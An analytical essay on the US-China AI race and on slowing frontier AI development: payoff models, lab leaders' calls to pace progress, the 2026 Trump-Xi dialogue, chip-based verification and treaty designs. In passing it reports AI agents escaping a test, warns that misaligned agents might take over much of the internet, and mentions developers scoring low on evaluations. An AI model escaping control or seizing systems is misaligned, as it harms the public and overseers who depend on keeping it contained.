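| **Racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 0.3** | 0.39 |
| **Racing raises the chance of catastrophe only to 0.15** | 0.82 |
| **The rival is so careless that holding back carries a 0.2 chance of catastrophe too** | 1 (racing is better unless the two wins are equally good) |
| **The rival races in response, so the chance of winning stays at 0.4** | Racing is never better |

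The risk of dictatorship at home can also change the answer. Suppose the rival's win is worth 0.5 and a dictatorship at home would be just as bad. If a rushed, secret project risked such a dictatorship and a slower one did not, an 18% chance of dictatorship would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

The effect of racing on the chance of winning is the easiest of these numbers to study, because computing power is partly visible. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so slowing down might sacrifice little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would slow progress by perhaps 1 or 2%. If they are right, racing improves the odds much less than in the example. But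 each American company has only part of the country's computing power. If three companies had equal shares and China put all of its computing power into one project, each company would have only three times as much as that project.

The amount by which racing raises the chance of catastrophe is much less certain. We have no examples of superintelligence built at different speeds to compare. It also depends on how people behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, and so rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

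The value of a rival's win is at least as uncertain, and more evidence would settle only part of it. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend. People also disagree about how bad permanent authoritarian rule would be compared with extinction. When physicists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. In this example, a government that considered a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe would race even if racing meant a 48% chance of catastrophe. Someone in a third country would be ruled by foreigners whoever won, so they might see much less difference between the two wins.

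Katzke and Futerman show how such a government could decide to race. In their example, it thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision.

The rival's reaction matters just as much in *Against racing to AGI*, which starts from a prisoner's dilemma and revises the payoffs in three steps. The table shows one side's payoffs.

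| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As supporters of racing see it** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the dangers of racing** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting that the winner gains a decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice once they lower the value of winning alone to 3, but it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the other side races. The game becomes an assurance game only when they include the benefits of cooperation. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman assume a larger advantage for joint restraint. Their payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone,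 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so a chance above one in nine is enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that certainty unrealistic, partly because a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would continue development, but as slowly as possible without losing. The case against racing is therefore much stronger if the two countries can reach an agreement and each can check that the other is keeping it.

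## Can rivals agree to slow down?

Rivals can probably agree to slow down, but only if each can check what the others are doing, and nobody has yet built a reliable way to do that. In 2026 the heads of several leading American companies asked for a slower pace, but President Trump refused to impose one. The United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build.

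### What the companies asked for

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The term "prisoner's dilemma" fits the companies' position fairly well. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so even executives who want a slower pace have a reason to wait for somebody else to slow down first.

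Their employees tried to get around this by appealing to the government. Within a day of its publication on July 28, more than 1,200 staff at the leading laboratories, including some senior executives, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI itself responded that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI, which commits it to very little. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz defends the limited request by arguing that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate in an emergency unless they have prepared for it.

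Dario Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies should slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. They can learn far more from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

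The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It has a precedent in banking, where some regulators place supervisors inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because a company is more likely to keep to a limit if someone inside its rivals' offices can confirm that the rivals are keeping to it too.

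Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call for a slowdown. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that it gained support within two days. Backing the call required no sacrifice, however, and did not commit any of the three to holding back a particular model.

On September 29, the White House answered with a voluntary accord, signed by Trump and six AI companies, on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, which advanced the first step of Amodei's plan, but it left out the limit on pace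 that the evaluators were supposed to check.

In November, Amodei called for a law and set out five principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement and control how fast the strongest models advance. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also disclosed in the essay that Anthropic had delayed training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

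### How much of the lead would a wait use up?

A developer that waits 90 days loses less than 90 days of progress, because its staff can keep working with the previous model. Losing the full 90 days would use up a large part of the American leaders' advantage in hacking, where the best open Chinese model is six or seven months behind.

Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. During a 90-day wait, the developer still makes the progress that would take 90/s days with the new model. The wait therefore delays the developer by 90 × (1 − 1/s) days.

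| How much faster research would be with the new model | Time lost in a 90-day wait | Full waits that fit into a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5 times** | 30 days | 6 |
| **2 times** | 45 days | 4 |
| **3 times** | 60 days | 3 |
| **10 times** | 81 days | 2 |

At today's pace, the United States could probably pause several times without losing its lead, even if China never paused. Each pause would use up more of that lead as AI becomes more useful for research, and would use up the most during an intelligence explosion, when safety researchers would most need the extra time.

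The top American companies have much less room to slow down alone, as they are at most about two months apart by the AI Futures Project's estimate. A law that makes all of them wait leaves their order roughly unchanged. This is the best argument for legislation over promises, and it explains why a chief executive might sincerely want to be regulated.

The rule would also need a good definition of "much stronger". If the wait applied to any model at least 20% better than the last one, a company could build five models in a row, each 15% better, and double its capabilities without waiting (1.15^5 is about 2). Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait. They would still have to choose a measure of capability, and the evaluators would have to make sure the company wasn't deliberately scoring low on it.

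### Objections at home

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies in many industries have welcomed rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. A safety review that costs $20 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that brings in $100 million.

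The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Reviews and audits could keep newcomers out unless the law exempts everyone below the frontier. But the wait falls first on whichever company has the strongest model and gives the others time to catch up, so a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule. Such a company could still profit from the whole package, and Anthropic would certainly gain from the tighter chip controls it also wants.

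Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is another critic. A rule that delays the leaders could help Meta while it trails them, but Meta is spending heavily in the hope of overtaking them, and if it succeeded, the rule would delay Meta too.

Trump objects that slowing down would surrender the American lead over China. The table above partly answers this objection, because it suggests that a few waits would use up only part of the lead. But nobody knows how many waits safety would require. Once the lead is gone, an American law can achieve little more by itself, and the plan depends on China.

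American competition law is a separate obstacle to any agreement the companies make on their own. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better products closely resembles an agreement to limit production. Good intentions are unlikely to excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had discouraged competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

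Rivals can slow down together without breaking antitrust law. Companies are allowed to lobby jointly for a law, and a limit that Congress imposes on everyone is not an agreement between competitors. The government can also protect particular agreements from antitrust action, as it did in 2020 when it let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. Politics is a bigger obstacle than the law, because either route needs an administration or a Congress that wants the slowdown.

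### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. Chinese and US officials had prepared for the visit during trade talks a few days earlier, where they also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Both governments published lists of what the leaders had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes the same two items in nearly the same words.

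| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The difference in names means little, since the American government now calls AI of every kind "super intelligence".

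Neither text includes limits, inspections or a promise to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts CBS consulted valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

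The incident channel could be useful even without a wider agreement. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers. A call from Washington might persuade them that it was an accident and help them stop it.

But a government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident. The message is much more believable if it arrives before the victim notices anything and includes information that a real attacker would keep secret, such as how to shut the agents down. Sending such a message requires companies to tell their government about an escape within hours, and officials to pass on embarrassing details to a rival. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements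 did not indicate who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that the two countries expected to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be a practical start, because two governments that test models in the same way can at least mean the same thing when they call one dangerous.

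The clearest result concerned weapons. After returning from China, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is wider than the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who had to approve 1,000 AI-chosen targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours, and it is hard to say whether that counts as involvement. It would also be hard for either country to tell from outside whether the other's officers were making decisions or only approving whatever the AI chose.

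BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on managing the safety of AI. That report is unconfirmed and fits badly with Trump's remarks at the summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. A government can reject worldwide regulation and still accept a narrow deal with one rival, but it would be unwise to assume the guardrails exist until one of the two governments publishes them.

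It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had understood the exchange to be the leaders' own meeting. If so, it took place, because BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, without defining the term. But a conversation between two presidents does not replace specialists comparing test results, and there is no public sign that any specialists did so.

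Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The United States had tightened its restrictions just before the meeting. Amodei wants Washington to cooperate with China on safety while holding firm on chips. These aims conflict because chip controls give China a reason to build up its own supply without the records a future inspector would need. The controls also give the United States something to offer in return for inspections, if it is willing to give them up.

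### What each side would have to check

A promise to slow down is worth little unless rivals can tell when someone breaks it. To check that a country is keeping to a limit on large training runs, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips it has, where they are, and what they are being used for.

Chips are easiest to count when they are new, because very few factories can make them. Older chips are harder to count because they are scattered among buyers, and smugglers have moved some across borders. Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, so inspectors who accounted for 99.9% of them would still miss 20,000. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40% of its advertised maximum, those 20,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in less than five months. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says most of the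 Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that.

Finding out what a known chip is doing is a different kind of problem, which satellites cannot solve. Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works in several steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of the training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at various points.
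3. Inspectors choose parts of the log at random and repeat that part of the training.
4. If the result matches the fingerprints, the log is probably genuine. If it doesn't, the developer was doing something else with the chips.

Random checks let an inspector test a developer's log without repeating all of it. If the developer has falsified 5% of the log, an inspector who repeats 60 randomly chosen segments has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1% is false, the chance falls to 45%, so a developer willing to cheat slowly would falsify as little as possible.

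The scheme depends on chips that both countries trust. China has already accused Nvidia of hiding security risks in the H20, and it would be suspicious of an American chip that reports how its owner uses it. The United States would be equally suspicious of a Chinese one. Inspectors also need enough information to detect cheating but not enough to copy the model, which is difficult because a developer's training log contains nearly enough detail to reproduce it.

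American officials would mainly fear a secret data centre or a stolen model. Chinese officials would worry about the private companies that own the largest American systems, because these companies use their best models internally for months before the public hears of them. China would want access to those models, and the companies would probably resist that more than an inspection of their data centres. Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators, and this could serve as a precedent if China trusted the evaluators or if some of them were Chinese.

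Some things are nearly impossible to check. A better training method can exist as a few pages of text or in one researcher's head.

### Why limits on computing power wear out

Most proposals limit computing power because chips are easier to see than methods. But better methods get more out of every chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer three years from now could match today's 10^26-calculation run with about 3.7 × 10^24 calculations, one twenty-seventh as many.

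The table shows how many H100 chips it would take to match the capabilities of today's 10^26 run in 100 days, assuming the same chip speed as before. The last column assumes that AI does much of the research and algorithms improve tenfold a year.

| Years from now | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| **1** | 9,600 | 2,900 |
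| **2** | 3,200 | 290 |
| **3** | 1,100 | 29 |

A cluster of 29,000 chips needs roughly 40 megawatts of electricity and a large building with conspicuous cooling equipment, while 29 chips need about 40 kilowatts and fit into a back room. Satellites would be useless for finding the smaller cluster, though spies might still find the people involved.

A treaty could lower its limit every year to keep pace, but each reduction would subject more hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses to inspection. At some point the inspections would cost more than governments were willing to pay, or would intrude on too many people.

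I think limits on computing power could partly solve this problem if they covered experiments as well as final training runs. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so such limits would slow the progress that undermines them. If the improvement in algorithms fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a limit would take eight years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in three. But governments cannot erase knowledge of existing methods, and a limit that applied only to training would leave a country free to run thousands of AI systems as researchers on its remaining chips. Limits on computing power can delay advances in AI by years, and those who use them need a plan for that time.

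### Three designs and how they handle cheating

Proposals for an international agreement fall into three broad groups. Under a moratorium, everyone stops before AI reaches some level of capability. In a joint project, several countries build advanced AI together and forbid anyone else from doing so. With staged limits, development continues under rules that become stricter or looser at agreed points.

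One way to compare them is by how long a cheat would have to work in secret to gain a decisive advantage, and how likely the others are to notice in that time. If inspectors have a chance d of catching a secret project in any month, and the project takes T months, it finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − d)^T. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Months of secret work | Chance of detection each month | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
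|---|---|---|---|
| **Moratorium, at the start** | 24 | 10% | 8% |
| **Moratorium, after algorithms have improved** | 12 | 10% | 28% |
| **Joint project, a member leaves with its methods** | 6 | 10% | 53% |
| **Staged limits, late stage, same inspections** | 6 | 10% | 53% |
| **Staged limits, late stage, better inspections** | 6 | 30% | 12% |

**A moratorium** has the simplest rule, because any large training run breaks it and inspectors don't have to judge what the run is for. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 calculations and put any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach that limit, so a cheat would have to use a bigger cluster, which would be monitored, or spread the work over many small ones.

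A moratorium makes cheating more rewarding as more countries comply. If all the honest countries have stopped, a single secret project can take the lead even if it works slowly. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew under similar conditions. Honest countries would also lose skilled teams during a long halt, so they would respond more slowly when they discovered a cheat. The table shows that a moratorium protects less as algorithms improve, unless the treaty also slows research.

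**A joint project** would reduce the incentive to cheat. In the RAND model described earlier, a state gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, where A is the value of coming first and B the value of coming second. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain was 1.6. If the project guaranteed each member country most of the benefits, whoever made the breakthrough, B might rise to 8, and the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.4. With the danger of AI unchanged at c = 1, this would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

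The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023 by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would give one international laboratory the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and have its members enforce a moratorium everywhere else. Enforcement would require the same inspections as any other moratorium. Each member's scientists would also learn the project's best methods and could take them home, so a country that left would be much closer to a decisive system than one that had spent the same years obeying a moratorium. The members would have to keep the essential chips and models where no single government could seize them, and agree on who controls the result. An obedient superintelligence in the hands of one institution would also have no rival to restrain it. Trump has ruled out working with China on the technology, so for now this is the furthest of the three designs from being adopted.

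**Staged limits** require less trust at first. *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) and a convention proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) both take this approach, and Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is a small domestic version. Countries might start by exchanging test results, then register their large data centres, and then accept a limit on training that inspectors can check. If one cheats early on, the others have lost only a little and can quickly return to their previous pace because their researchers are still at work.

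This gives the threat of punishment a chance to work. Restraint in a repeated game lasts only if a rival can respond before the cheater benefits, and small steps limit the gain from any one violation. But as permitted systems approach AGI, a cheater needs less secret work to get there, and inspections that were good enough in the first stage may fail in the last. In the table, the monthly chance of detection has to rise from 10% to 30% to bring the risk back to about where a moratorium started. An agreement could address this by making each step forward depend on inspections that have already passed a test. For example, each country could hide a few chips and see whether the inspectors found them.

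If the inspections stopped improving, that condition would turn into a moratorium, and some governments would be tempted to declare the inspections good enough. Staged limits are also easier to bend than a flat ban, because somebody has to decide when a stage is complete, and a country that expects to be ahead in the next stage will want to move on early.

None of the designs by itself settles how to respond to a country caught cheating. Resuming the race punishes the cheater, but it also brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Cutting off chips would hurt a country that imports them much more than one that makes its own. Sabotage might stop the secret project, but it might also start a war. A government deciding whether to cheat will consider which penalties its rivals would really impose, so a mild but certain penalty could deter it better than a severe one they would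 be afraid to use.

The United States and China could begin the first stage without settling any of this, by using the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September to agree on common tests and on what counts as an incident. A register of large clusters would be harder to negotiate, but it is easiest to compile now, while a frontier training run still needs a building that is visible in satellite images.
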